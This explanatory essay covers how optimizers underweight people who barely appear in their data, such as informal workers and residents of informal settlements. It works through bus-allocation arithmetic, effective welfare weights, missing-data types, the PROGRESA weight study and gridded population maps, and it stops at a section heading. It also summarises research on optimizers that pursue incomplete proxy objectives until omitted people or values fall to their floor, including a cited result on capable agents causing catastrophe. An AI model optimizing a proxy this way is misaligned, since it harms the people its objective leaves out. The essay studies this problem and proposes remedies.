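# Whose preferences an AI optimizer serves when many people are missing from its data

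## Who is missing from the data an optimizer uses

An optimizer is a system that chooses actions, such as picking a route, setting a price or deciding who is eligible for aid, to maximize a numerical objective. It computes the objective from recorded data, for example minutes of waiting saved or loans repaid. Governments and companies use optimizers to route buses, match riders to drivers, score borrowers, select families for cash payments and, in Kenya, set health premiums for people who have no payslip.

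All of these systems depend on records, and in many countries a large part of the population leaves few of them. A street vendor has no payroll entry, and a family in a settlement built without planning permission may have no address. Such people form the barely visible population of a system. The system affects them, but its data omit them, undercount them or describe them through poor proxies, which are recorded traits that stand in for something nobody recorded. This matters for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, because a system can maximize its objective without any malfunction and still serve only the people in its records.

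### A city deciding where to run buses

Suppose a city can afford one more bus route, and two districts could use it. Its planners' objective is to save passengers as many total minutes of waiting each day as possible. A route in the north would save 4,000 passengers 5 minutes each, or 20,000 minutes in total. A route in the south would save 3,000 passengers 10 minutes each, or 30,000 minutes, so the south should get the route.

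However, the planners take their passenger numbers from smart cards, and only 1,000 of the 3,000 southern passengers own one. The others pay cash to minibus drivers. The recorded saving in the south is therefore 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 minutes, half the northern figure, and the optimizer picks the north. The calculation contains no mistakes, but the average southern passenger counts for a third as much as a northern one with the same gain. The next section discusses this reduction under the term "effective weight".

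The numbers are illustrative, but the setting is common. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable cities and communities*, 61.5 per cent of residents in a sample of some 400 cities had convenient access to public transport in 2025, up from 53.2 per cent in 2020. It also reports that lower-income residents fill the gaps with informal and semi-formal transit. A smart-card database does not record cash fares paid on private minibuses.

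The city uses data at three points in its decision. First, planners train a model on past trips to predict how many people would ride a proposed service. They then compute the objective by adding up the predicted savings for all the passengers they know of. Some months after the route opens, they check the results by comparing waiting times before and after. A person can be missing from the data at any of these points, and adding them at one does not add them at the other two.

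Suppose the city sends staff door to door and corrects the number of southern passengers to 3,000. If its demand model was trained only on data from card holders in well-served districts, it may still predict that just a third of southerners would leave the minibuses, and the estimated saving would fall back to 10,000 minutes. Card records also leave out these southerners, so when the city checks the results, it will correctly see that waits in the north fell and conclude that it chose well. Interviewing passengers at bus stops would hardly help, because it would miss people who live far from any stop.

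### Informal workers, unregistered traders and informal settlements

An informal worker is someone whose work leaves no payroll, tax or social-security record. The official statistical definition, which an international conference of labour statisticians adopted in 2023, is somewhat wider. It includes any activity for pay or profit that formal arrangements such as commercial law, income tax, labour law and social security do not cover "in law or in practice", as quoted by WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers. Because of the words "in practice", the definition includes many people who work for formal companies. It covers employees whose employers keep their jobs off the books, and domestic workers whom labour law does not protect.

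Statisticians place unregistered traders in the informal sector, a term that refers to enterprises, whereas "informal employment" refers to jobs. The typical informal enterprise does not appear in any national register, has no legal identity apart from its owner, and keeps no complete accounts for tax purposes. A bank that wants to lend to a market stall therefore has no balance sheet to read and often cannot tell the stall's money from the household's.

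The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives the newest global figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. In 2025, 57.9 per cent of the world's employed people worked informally, compared with 57.4 per cent in 2015, so the share barely changed despite a decade of efforts to formalize work. In 2025, it was 87.6 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, 85.6 per cent in Southern Asia, 51.2 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 8.1 per cent in Northern America and Europe. ILO's *Enterprises, supply chains and the transition to formality* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of enterprises are informal. More than three quarters of informal employment is in enterprises with fewer than ten workers.

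An informal settlement is housing that people built without official title or planning. UN statistics usually count informal settlements together with slums. *Metadata on SDG Indicator 11.1.1* (2020), from UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities and housing, defines a slum household as one that lacks at least one of five things: improved water, improved sanitation, sufficient living area, a durable dwelling and security of tenure. An expert meeting agreed on this definition in 2002. UN-Habitat's *SDG 11 Global Report 2026* (2026) puts the combined population of slums and informal settlements at more than 1.16 billion in 2024, about a quarter of all city dwellers. It has grown by over 130 million since 2015, nearly double the increase of the decade before.

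These global totals show only how many people are at risk of a poor record in the datasets that governments and lenders traditionally use, and those people may still appear in others. Statisticians know the extent of informal work mainly from household surveys, in which a national office interviews a sample of households that includes informal workers. A sample is enough to estimate that nine workers in ten are informal, but an optimizer that sets a premium for a particular street vendor needs that vendor's earnings, which the sample cannot supply. Some informal workers are recorded in detail by private companies. A driver who finds passengers through an app may have no payslip and no pension, while the company behind the app stores every trip the driver makes.

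### Absent, undercounted and distorted

People can be barely visible in three ways, and each of them misleads an optimizer differently.

Some people are *absent*, meaning the dataset has no entry for them. Someone without a phone does not appear in call detail records, a phone operator's log of calls and texts, and someone without an address may be unable to register for a service that requires one. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* reports that 79 per cent of adults have an account at a bank, a mobile-money provider or a similar institution, so about one in five has no account history that a lender's model could use. Absence is hard to detect from the data alone, because a table of customers has no blank rows for the people who never became customers.

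An *undercounted* group appears in the data at a fraction of its real size. A planner may have a figure of 20,000 residents for a settlement that houses 60,000. One cause is that the count is old. Claudio Persello of the University of Twente, quoted in Report.az's *About 90% of slum population lives in lower-income countries* (2026), pointed out that censuses can take up to ten years to update and that deprived urban areas often do not appear on official maps or in statistics. Informal settlements change faster than that. Their residents build homes and add infrastructure step by step (UN-Habitat, 2025), so a count can be accurate on the day and badly out of date a few years later. Undercounting is easier to detect than absence because a second source can contradict the first. For example, a satellite image may show three times as many roofs as the census would imply. But this check requires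 a second source, and UN-Habitat warns that recent cuts to traditional data collection and to key surveys have weakened the evidence on cities in many countries.

A *distorted* record is one that exists and looks complete but describes the person wrongly. The standard example is income estimated by a proxy means test, a formula that a government may use where people have no payslips. It predicts a household's income or consumption from traits such as roof material and assets. The formula may place a widow well above her actual income because she lives under a good tile roof that her husband paid for when he had work, and place a family with steady earnings and a thatched roof below theirs. Distortion is the only one of the three that can work in a person's favour. It is also the one an audit is most likely to miss, because every field in the record has a value.

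The same person can be affected by all three in different systems. The widow might be missing from a bank's files and live in a neighbourhood the census undercounts, while the aid agency has a full but misleading description of her house.

### Direct and social alignment

Discussions of AI alignment often leave open whose goals a system is supposed to pursue. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organization that creates and controls it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. To be *socially aligned*, it must pursue goals consistent with those of society and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people who aren't part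 of a decision.

Two stories in the paper illustrate the difference. Ted builds software to screen résumés and removes race from the training data to avoid racial bias. The software infers race from names, addresses and schools, and the bias returns. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model to raise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and keeps going. This is a failure of social alignment only, since the model does what Mark wants.

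The bus route fits neither story neatly. If the city really meant to help all passengers, it is in Ted's position. Korinek and Balwit divide delegation to an AI system into steps. The operator identifies its goals and conveys them to the system, which turns them into actions. The city went wrong in conveying its goal, because "passengers" became "card holders" when the goal was put into the software. But if a transit agency runs the buses under a contract that rewards it for shorter waits among card holders, the optimizer does what its operator wants, and the southern passengers are worse off. Which description is right depends on what one takes the operator's goal to be, and in a public body that is often unclear even to the people who work there. The second description fits a private lender more naturally, because the lender wants profit from its borrowers, and a trader with no credit record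 is not one of them.

In this second case, direct alignment succeeds and social alignment fails, and this can happen without anyone like Mark, who had a figure for polarization and chose to disregard it. No such figure exists for people who are missing from the data. The agency sets a sensible target, and its engineers compute it from card records because those are cheap and already on the server. The optimizer then raises the recorded total, and an evaluator working from the same records confirms the improvement. Everyone involved has done competent work, but none of the numbers they looked at include the loss in the south. Southern residents may complain, but they will have only anecdotes to set against a measured gain of 20,000 minutes a day.

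Korinek and Balwit argue that social misalignment typically comes from conflicts between individual and group goals, which they propose to resolve through governance, including social norms, laws, markets and the design of the systems themselves. Their benchmark is a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by the welfare of everyone affected. They accept that the ideal version is unattainable and that in practice society can rank only some outcomes against others. This approach seems right for conflicts like Mark's, but it is less clearly sufficient for people who barely appear in the data, because even a partial ranking requires somebody to know who is affected and by how much. A regulator who relies on the agency's card records, or on a census that misses the same streets, will approve the northern route in good faith.

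### Objectives, information and principals

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix divides the problem more finely. LaCroix starts from the principal-agent framework in economics, which covers cases where one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) and cannot be sure that the agent will act as the principal would wish. When the principal is a human and the agent is an AI system, misalignment can arise along three axes.

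The *objectives* axis concerns how well the quantity a system maximizes matches the principal's true goal. The match is never complete, since designers tend to choose what is easy to measure, and the system has no access to the goal behind the measure. The *information* axis concerns how well people can observe, understand and verify what the system does. The *principals* axis concerns whose interests count. Here LaCroix distinguishes shareholders, who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system, from stakeholders, whom it affects whether or not they have any part in it.

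LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that improving a system along one does not guarantee improving it along the others. A system may have a perfect objective and still be misaligned because nobody can verify its outputs. Another may perform almost perfectly and transparently, yet benefit one group at the expense of the rest.

In practice the axes interact, and LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests. Arrest records measure police activity better than they measure crime. Districts that were heavily policed have more recorded arrests, so the software sends more officers there, and those officers make more arrests. LaCroix puts the biased arrest data on the objectives axis in one passage and on the information axis in another. This overlap makes it harder to classify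 failures by axis, but it probably reflects how bad data affect a system. The example also shows that having too many records can harm people, as it does the residents of those districts.

The bus case has problems on all three axes. Card holders' waiting times are a poor proxy for all passengers' waiting times. The city cannot discover this from its own evaluation because it uses data from the same cards. Card holders are also users of the system, which makes them shareholders in LaCroix's sense, while the cash-paying passengers in the south are only stakeholders. LaCroix expects the most consequential misalignment to occur where those two groups are distinct.

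Working on only one axis would therefore achieve little. The city could publish its source code, but the southern passengers would still be missing from the total. It could replace waiting time with a better measure, such as the number of jobs within an hour's travel, but still compute it only for card holders. It could give southern residents seats on the planning board, where they could at least object, but the board would have no estimate of how much the northern route harms them. LaCroix concludes that alignment is more a matter of governance than of engineering, specifically of institutions that let affected people contest how a system works. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so the city could use it to locate the failure in the bus case but not to calculate how many minutes the south has lost.

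## How an objective weights people it records badly

To work out what the southern passengers lose, one needs a measure of welfare that includes them. Economists usually write it as a weighted sum. Let uᵢ(a) be what person i gains from an action a, such as a new timetable. Let wᵢ be that person's *welfare weight*, meaning how much one unit of their gain counts compared with one unit of somebody else's. Social welfare is then

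W(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)

If every weight is 1, a minute saved counts the same whoever saves it. A government that wants to favour the poor gives them larger weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) notes a theoretical reason for using a weighted sum. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a society's preferences must take this form if they obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk and the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. The theorem does not determine the weights, so somebody still has to choose them.

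### Effective weights

An optimizer can add up gains only for the people in its data. Suppose person i appears there with probability pᵢ, their coverage probability, and let Rᵢ be 1 if they appear and 0 if they do not. The optimizer then maximizes a recorded objective:

R₁w₁u₁(a) + R₂w₂u₂(a) + … + Rₙwₙuₙ(a)

The average value of Rᵢ is pᵢ, so the expected value of this sum is

p₁w₁u₁(a) + p₂w₂u₂(a) + … + pₙwₙuₙ(a)

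This has the same form as social welfare, but with wᵢpᵢ, the person's *effective weight*, in place of wᵢ. For the southern passengers in the bus case, pᵢ was one third.

Only the ratios between effective weights affect the decision. If everyone has a coverage probability of 0.5, the expected objective halves for every possible action and the best action stays the same. A city can therefore plan its buses quite well with records that miss half the people in every district, but it can plan them badly with records that cover 95 per cent of its people if the other 5 per cent all live in one settlement. The overall coverage rate, which a data supplier is most likely to advertise, is a poor guide to how well the city can plan.

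The derivation assumes that the action does not change who appears in the data. This is often false over several years. A new bus route turns some of its passengers into card holders, so gaining buses raises a district's coverage probability the next year, and losing them lowers it.

The objective the optimizer maximizes also differs from the expected objective. If thousands of people drop out of the records independently, the recorded total will be close to its expected value. But people in informal settlements often drop out together, because a mapmaker left out the whole settlement. With a coverage probability of 0.1, one such settlement in ten is on the map and its residents count fully, while residents of the other nine do not count at all.

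When a person's record is distorted, their effective weight includes one more factor. Suppose a widow lives on $2 a day, but a proxy means test estimates $4. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already has, a common assumption, she appears to gain half as much from each dollar of aid as she really does. Her effective weight is therefore wᵢ × pᵢ × ½. If the test underestimates what a household lives on, the factor is above 1.

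### Data missing at random and not at random

A coverage probability describes how many people are missing but not which ones. For example, a planner might use phone data to estimate how much time a new route would save in a settlement of 1,000 commuters. Half of the commuters own smartphones, appear in the data with probability 0.8 and would save 5 minutes each. The rest own basic phones, appear with probability 0.2 and would save 15 minutes each because they live further from the existing stops. The true saving is 500 × 5 + 500 × 15 = 10,000 minutes. The data contain about 400 smartphone owners and 100 others, so the recorded saving is about 400 × 5 + 100 × 15 = 3,500 minutes.

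A planner who knows each group's coverage can correct the total by dividing each group's recorded minutes by its coverage, which gives 2,000 ÷ 0.8 + 1,500 ÷ 0.2 = 10,000 minutes. If the planner knows only that the data cover half the settlement, doubling the recorded total gives 7,000 minutes, which is 30 per cent too low because the people with the most to gain are also the least likely to appear. Statisticians call data like these *missing at random*, meaning that among people who share the same known traits, here the type of phone, the chance of appearing does not depend on the missing quantity. The term is misleading, because the gaps are far from random across the settlement as a whole.

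Data are *missing not at random* if that chance depends on the missing quantity even among people with the same known traits. Suppose the planner uses bus card data instead of phone data. A woman who walks for an hour because no bus reaches her street makes no bus trips, so she is missing because of the lack of service that the planner wants to measure. Dividing by coverage cannot fix this, because the card holders in her district are people who do have a usable bus, and counting each of them five times does not show what she would gain from having one. The planner also cannot tell from the card data which kind of gap they have. Finding out requires collecting information about the missing people, and a later section covers how to do that and how to reweight.

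### Weighting by purchasing power

Effective weights can also differ among people whose records are perfect. Many objectives measure a gain by *willingness to pay*, the most a person would pay for it. Companies do this implicitly when they maximize revenue, and public agencies sometimes do it when they put a money value on travel time.

Suppose a faster trip would bring the same welfare gain to a street vendor who earns $3 a day and an office worker who earns $30. A dollar matters more to the vendor, so she will pay less for the trip. For a small gain, willingness to pay is uᵢ ÷ mᵢ, where uᵢ is the person's welfare gain and mᵢ is the welfare that one more dollar brings them. If mᵢ falls in proportion to income yᵢ, as in the example of the widow, then willingness to pay is proportional to yᵢuᵢ. An objective that adds up willingness to pay therefore weights each person's welfare gain by their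 income, and the vendor counts for a tenth as much as the office worker. If she also appears in the data with probability 0.1, she counts for a hundredth as much.

The usual defence of such an objective is that it maximises the total gain in money terms, and that taxes and benefits can then compensate the losers. This argument is reasonable where a tax office knows who the losers are, but weaker for informal workers, because a government will struggle to find and compensate people whose incomes it has not recorded. Better data on bus trips would not help with this. An agency can avoid the problem by valuing everybody's time at the same rate, but a company that depends on fares has little reason to do so.

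### Two districts and 100 buses

The city in the bus-route example had to choose between north and south, but cities more often divide a fleet, and poor records then shift the division. Suppose a city has 100 buses for two districts. The mapped district has 60,000 commuters, all in the data. The unmapped district has 40,000, each of whom appears with probability 0.1, so the data contain about 4,000 of them. A district with N commuters and b buses gets a total benefit of N × ln(b), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra bus adds less benefit than the one before. All welfare weights are 1.

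One more bus adds about N ÷ b to a district's benefit. The best division makes this gain equal in both districts, since otherwise the city could do better by moving a bus. With the true populations, 60,000 ÷ b₁ = 40,000 ÷ b₂, which gives the mapped district 60 buses and the unmapped one 40. With the recorded populations, 60,000 ÷ b₁ = 4,000 ÷ b₂, and the optimizer assigns them about 94 and 6.

Under the correct plan, both districts have one bus per 1,000 commuters. Under the recorded plan, the mapped district has one per 640 and the unmapped district has one per 6,400. If the city divided its buses correctly, it could produce the same total welfare with about 62 buses as the recorded plan does with 100. The poor records therefore reduce total welfare as much as scrapping about 38 buses would.

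For any coverage probability p, the unmapped district gets 200p ÷ (3 + 2p) buses. The table shows how the allocation of buses changes as p falls.

| Coverage probability in the unmapped district | Commuters on record there | Buses, mapped district | Buses, unmapped district | Correctly divided fleet with the same welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 95 |
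| 0.25 | 10,000 | 85.7 | 14.3 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 62 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 26 |

Missing half the commuters in one district lowers true welfare surprisingly little, by as much as losing 5 buses would. The loss grows quickly as more commuters are missed. As p approaches zero, so does the number of buses the unmapped district gets, and true welfare falls without limit because the logarithm of a number near zero is a very large negative number. The recorded objective does not reflect this fall. It approaches 60,000 × ln(100), the benefit of giving the mapped district the entire fleet.

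The unlimited loss comes from the choice of formula. People without buses walk or take minibuses, so their real losses have a limit. Replacing ln(b) with ln(1 + b) sets the benefit of having no buses at zero and hardly changes the correct division. But with this formula, the optimizer gives the unmapped district no buses once p falls below about 0.015, even though nearly 600 of its commuters are still in the data.

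The size of the shift also depends on how fast the benefit of extra buses declines. If the city wants to minimize total waiting time, and the average wait is proportional to 1 ÷ b, the correct division is 55 and 45, but the recorded data lead to 79 and 21. This error is smaller than with the 94 and 6 division, but the unmapped district still loses more than half its buses.

### Objectives that omit something entirely

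When p is zero, the objective omits the unmapped district. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a strong optimizer pursues an objective that leaves out part of what its principal values. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but can describe only J < L of them to a robot. The robot's proxy objective depends only on those J attributes, and the robot increases the objective's value step by step towards the highest it can reach.

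Resources in the model are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

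This is harmless if the floors are tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the human below any given level of utility, whichever attributes the objective omits and whatever algorithm the robot uses. First, for every level of utility, the states of the world that are possible and at least that good for the human must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Given such a floor, compactness is necessary as well as sufficient for this guarantee. Diminishing returns are one common way to meet the compactness condition.

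The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the objective. Total utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level. The same happens when the objective includes any other pair of these attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss things that one principal values, not people missing from data. Treating each attribute as the welfare of a person or a district, and the principal's utility as social welfare, is an interpretation, but it fits the two districts well when p is zero. The attributes are then the benefits per commuter, ln(b₁) and ln(b₂), and the fleet is the limited resource. The total is poor if either district gets almost no buses, yet the optimizer moves buses out of the unmapped district until it reaches the floor.

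The interpretation fits other cases less well. The theorem covers only people who are left out of the objective completely. A district with a coverage probability of 0.1 is still included, so it keeps 6 buses. The floor also depends on what the optimizer controls. A city can take away a settlement's existing buses, but a lender that ignores a market trader cannot take away her stall, so she only misses the gain from a loan. The model also assumes that everyone competes for the same resources. But a paved road or cleaner air helps unrecorded residents too, so an optimizer that pursues such things for the people in its data may do the others a lot of good.

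The theorem assumes that the principal cares about everything the objective leaves out. This describes a city that wants to serve all its commuters, but not a lender that wants only profit. The mathematics can still apply to the lender if society is the principal, but society did not write the lender's objective and may be unable to change it.

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is much harder to use when people are missing from the data. It requires the human to keep watching the world and rewrite the objective to include whatever currently adds the most benefit per unit of resources. With 94 buses in the mapped district and 6 in the unmapped one, an extra bus adds ten times as much benefit in the unmapped district, so the human should switch the objective to that district. But the model assumes that the human can see the full state of the world, and a planner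 who relies on smart-card data can't see the full state of the city.

The other remedy is to forbid the robot to change the omitted attributes. This is usually difficult because nobody can list them all. It may be easier when the data omits people, since a city needs to know only that a settlement exists to protect its buses from cuts. But such a rule also preserves old neglect, because a settlement that started with 6 buses would keep 6.

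A city could also optimize less. Suppose it starts with 50 buses in each district and moves them one at a time to raise the recorded objective. The first ten moves reach the true optimum, with 60 buses in the mapped district and 40 in the other. Every move after that does harm, and by the time the mapped district has 70 buses, the total is worse than at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about far more capable systems. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective produces a catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. The city would have difficulty finding the right amount, because the recorded objective keeps rising until the mapped district has 94 buses and the data don't show that it should stop at 60.

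### Recovering the weights behind an allocation

One can also work backwards from a decision to the weights that would justify it. Suppose a programme gives the same priority to two households, and a grant would raise the first household's welfare by 0.2 and the second's by 0.1. Equal priority implies that these gains are equally valuable, so each unit of the first household's welfare must have half the weight of a unit of the second's.

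Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, apply this reasoning to PROGRESA, a programme of cash payments to poor families that the Mexican government began in 1997. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Within each poor village, officials ranked households by a poverty score, a proxy means test based on traits such as housing materials, occupation and indigenous language. The score was designed to identify poor households, not to express how much the government valued one group's welfare relative to another's.

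The method starts with an estimate of how much each household would gain. This can be estimated for PROGRESA because administrators introduced it in random order. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 started in summer 1998 and 186 in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compare households in the two sets of villages on three outcomes: consumption per person, sick days among young children, and missed school days among older ones. On average, the programme raised the logarithm of consumption by 0.149, reduced sick days by 0.165 per child, and had almost no effect on missed school days. The researchers also let each effect vary with household traits, which gives every household its own predicted gain. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

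They then write the value of paying household i as

wᵢ × (b₁ × gain in consumption + b₂ × gain in health + b₃ × gain in schooling + a)

Here wᵢ is a welfare weight that depends on income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the household's head. The b's are the values that the policy places on each outcome, and a is the value of making the payment regardless of its effects. For any two households, this expression should be larger for the one the programme ranked higher, apart from random error. A ranking of 7,767 households yields many such comparisons, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that make the actual ranking most likely.

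A household might rank high because it gains a lot or because the policy favours households like it. If the same traits determined both, the data could not separate the two explanations. Björkegren and colleagues therefore also assume that some traits, namely the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household (such as the number of women aged 20 to 34), affect gains but not welfare weights. Two households with the same income, size and type of head but a different mix should have the same weight, so any difference in their ranks reflects how the policy values their gains.

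PROGRESA gave indigenous households priority, ranking them 0.606 log points (83 per cent) higher than non-indigenous households with otherwise identical traits. But once the method accounts for indigenous households' larger gains, their implied welfare weight is 0.174 log points lower than that of other households, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.042 to 0.225 lower. The paper describes this difference as 17.4 per cent, though an exact conversion gives about 16. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), an earlier version of the study with a different estimation method and a smaller sample, put the figure at 11.7 per cent.

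A programme that weighted all households equally would have given indigenous households a much larger priority, 1.987 log points instead of 0.606. The economists' plain-language summary, *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), points out that critics who accused PROGRESA of ethnic favouritism would have been overlooking this. The government changed the score in 2003, and the new version implies a slightly higher weight for indigenous households, by 0.062 log points. This is close to the 0.065 that the median respondent favoured in the economists' 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

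The negative sign of the original score's weight on indigenous households is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The weight turns positive if one measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or uses only whether a household was eligible instead of its full rank. It is also positive in versions that leave out consumption, which accounts for most of indigenous households' extra gain. In the first two checks, the weight is still much smaller than the ranking alone would imply. The safest conclusion is that PROGRESA favoured indigenous households far less than it seemed to, and may have disfavoured them slightly.

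The method also recovers weights that fit a decision, whether or not the people behind it intended them. An official who overestimated one group's gains will appear to undervalue that group. The method assumes the policy places no value on outcomes left out of the formula, such as long-term investment. And if treated families share money with their neighbours, as some did under PROGRESA, the calculation omits the neighbours' gains, which matters if some groups share more than others.

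The method's most serious limitation for barely visible populations is that it gives no estimate for people outside the experiment. The PROGRESA results cover only households in poor villages with at least one child aged five or under and another aged 6 to 16. For the 14 per cent of households that were ineligible, the economists had to extrapolate gains from the eligible ones, although the results are similar when the ineligible households are left out. According to the 2022 version, an analyst needs experimental variation in access to the programme for every type of person. A household that no surveyor visited has no predicted gain, so it cannot have an implied weight, even a low one.

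In the two-district example, this can mislead an auditor. An auditor who knows the true populations and the allocation of 93.75 and 6.25 buses can calculate that an extra bus adds 640 units of benefit in the mapped district and 6,400 in the unmapped one. The implied weight of an unmapped commuter is therefore 0.1, which equals the coverage probability. The auditor can see that something is wrong, but not whether the city dislikes these commuters or lacks a map of where they live. An auditor who relies on the city's records finds only 4,000 commuters in the unmapped district, calculates that an extra bus adds 640 units in both districts, and concludes that the city weights everyone equally.

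Surveys of what the public wants can have the same gap. For the 2022 version, the economists sampled residents from an online panel representative of computer users in Mexico. The panel probably left out many of the poorest families, whose priority the economists were asking about.

### Impact vectors and the people whose preferences are known

In August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues published a framework that links an AI system's choices to the welfare of each person it affects. It describes each outcome as a list of features. Each person has a *preference vector*, a list of numbers for how much they care about each feature. The system has an *impact vector*, which lists how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver, on average, than random choices would. Multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results gives the person's welfare.

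For example, let the features be minutes saved in the mapped district and in the unmapped one. A scheduling system with the impact vector (3, −1) saves 3 minutes in the first and loses 1 in the second. A commuter who cares only about the mapped district has the preference vector (1, 0) and a welfare of 3, while one who cares only about the unmapped district has (0, 1) and a welfare of −1.

This representation simplifies the math because welfare is a linear function of a model's impact vector, whereas it is a complicated function of the model's internal parameters. The achievable impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best one is a standard problem. A planner can also add constraints, such as a minimum level of welfare for every person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a minimum works like raising the welfare weights of exactly those people who would otherwise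 fall below it.

The framework also applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a single model on all their choices without regard to who made them. If the questions in training resemble those in use, the model has the same impact as a system that answers each question by picking one of its labelers at random and following that person's choice. A labeler's influence is therefore proportional to their share of the labels, and someone who supplied none has no influence. This is the effective-weight formula with the share of labels in place of the coverage probability.

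Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several training rules on 2,387 people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Maximizing total welfare and training on pooled feedback each left some of these people worse off than random choices would have. A welfare floor prevented this but lowered average welfare.

All of this assumes that the planner knows the preference vector of everyone the system affects, that these preferences are linear in the chosen features, and that the planner has already chosen everyone's welfare weights. The paper deliberately sets aside how to estimate preferences from limited data. That is a reasonable way to isolate the question of how to combine preferences, but for a population that barely appears in the data, estimation is most of the problem. Even the chatbot experiment, whose dataset had more than 3,000 annotators, kept only those with at least 20 responses, so the floor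 protected only them.

A planner who cannot learn every person's preferences can use a group's average instead, and the framework allows floors for groups. A survey of a few hundred residents might be enough to define a floor for the unmapped district. Reweighting the existing labelers cannot replace that survey. If all the labelers prefer one option on some question, a model that fits their labels exactly will favour that option under any reweighting, even if most of the people it affects would choose the other.

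## Counting people in informal settlements and remote villages

The planner in the two-district example needed one figure for each district, its population. Where the last census is old or gives totals only for large areas, planners often take this figure from gridded population data, which are maps that estimate how many people live in each small square, or cell, of land. Cells are usually between 30 metres and a kilometre wide. Health workers use such maps to plan vaccination campaigns, and survey teams use them to choose which households to visit.

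### Building a population grid

Most grids are top-down. Their producers start with census totals for administrative areas and spread each total over the cells inside the area. The simplest method gives every cell the same number of people. Other methods put people only in cells where satellite images show buildings. The most elaborate methods, such as the one used by WorldPop, a group at the University of Southampton, use a statistical model to assign more people to cells with features such as roads and bright lights at night. With all of these methods, the cells in an area still add up to its census total.

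To build a bottom-up population grid without a full census, field teams count everyone in a sample of small areas, and a model extrapolates from these counts to the rest of the country. A cruder method multiplies the number of buildings visible from above by an assumed number of people per building.

Both methods can miss people at several steps. A census total may be too low even before it is spread across a grid, because census staff often miss residents of informal settlements or count them at their family homes in the countryside. *The unseen population* (Breuer, Friesen and colleagues, 2024) cites a literature review that put the average undercount in slums at about 46 per cent. Old censuses add to the error. Around 2020, the top-down grids for Nigeria still relied on a 2006 census. Grid producers project old totals forward with general growth rates, so the undercount grows each year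 in settlements that grow faster than average.

Population estimates based on buildings also miss people. Software that outlines buildings in satellite images sometimes treats a block of adjoining roofs as one building. One bottom-up tool's default settings for urban Kenya are 3.6 people per household, 1.1 households per building and 63 per cent of buildings residential. That gives an average of about 2.5 people per building, far too few for the many buildings in Nairobi's slums that contain rows of one-room dwellings. In the countryside, the software may miss buildings entirely. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) reports that in one rural area, two existing datasets contained only 4 and 6 per cent of the buildings, while the paper's own dataset contained 84 per cent.

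Even when the total for a census area is correct, people can be assigned to the wrong cells. Suppose an area has 10,000 residents, of whom 4,000 live in a settlement that covers a tenth of the built-up land. If the producers assume equal density across that land, they assign 1,000 people to the settlement and 9,000 to the streets around it. Each settlement resident then has an effective weight of 0.25, and each of the other 6,000 residents has a weight of 1.5.

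Models that use roads and lights reduce this error but do not remove it. They learn from average densities over whole census areas, and some of them cannot predict a density higher than any in their training data. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* (Thomson, Leasure and colleagues, 2022) tested WorldPop's method on a simulated population in urban Namibia, where everyone's location was known. According to Breuer and colleagues, the main source of error was this averaging over large areas. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) also finds that GHS-POP, the European Commission's grid, shows too few people on the outskirts of Mexican cities and too many in the centres.

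### Residents' own counts in three African cities

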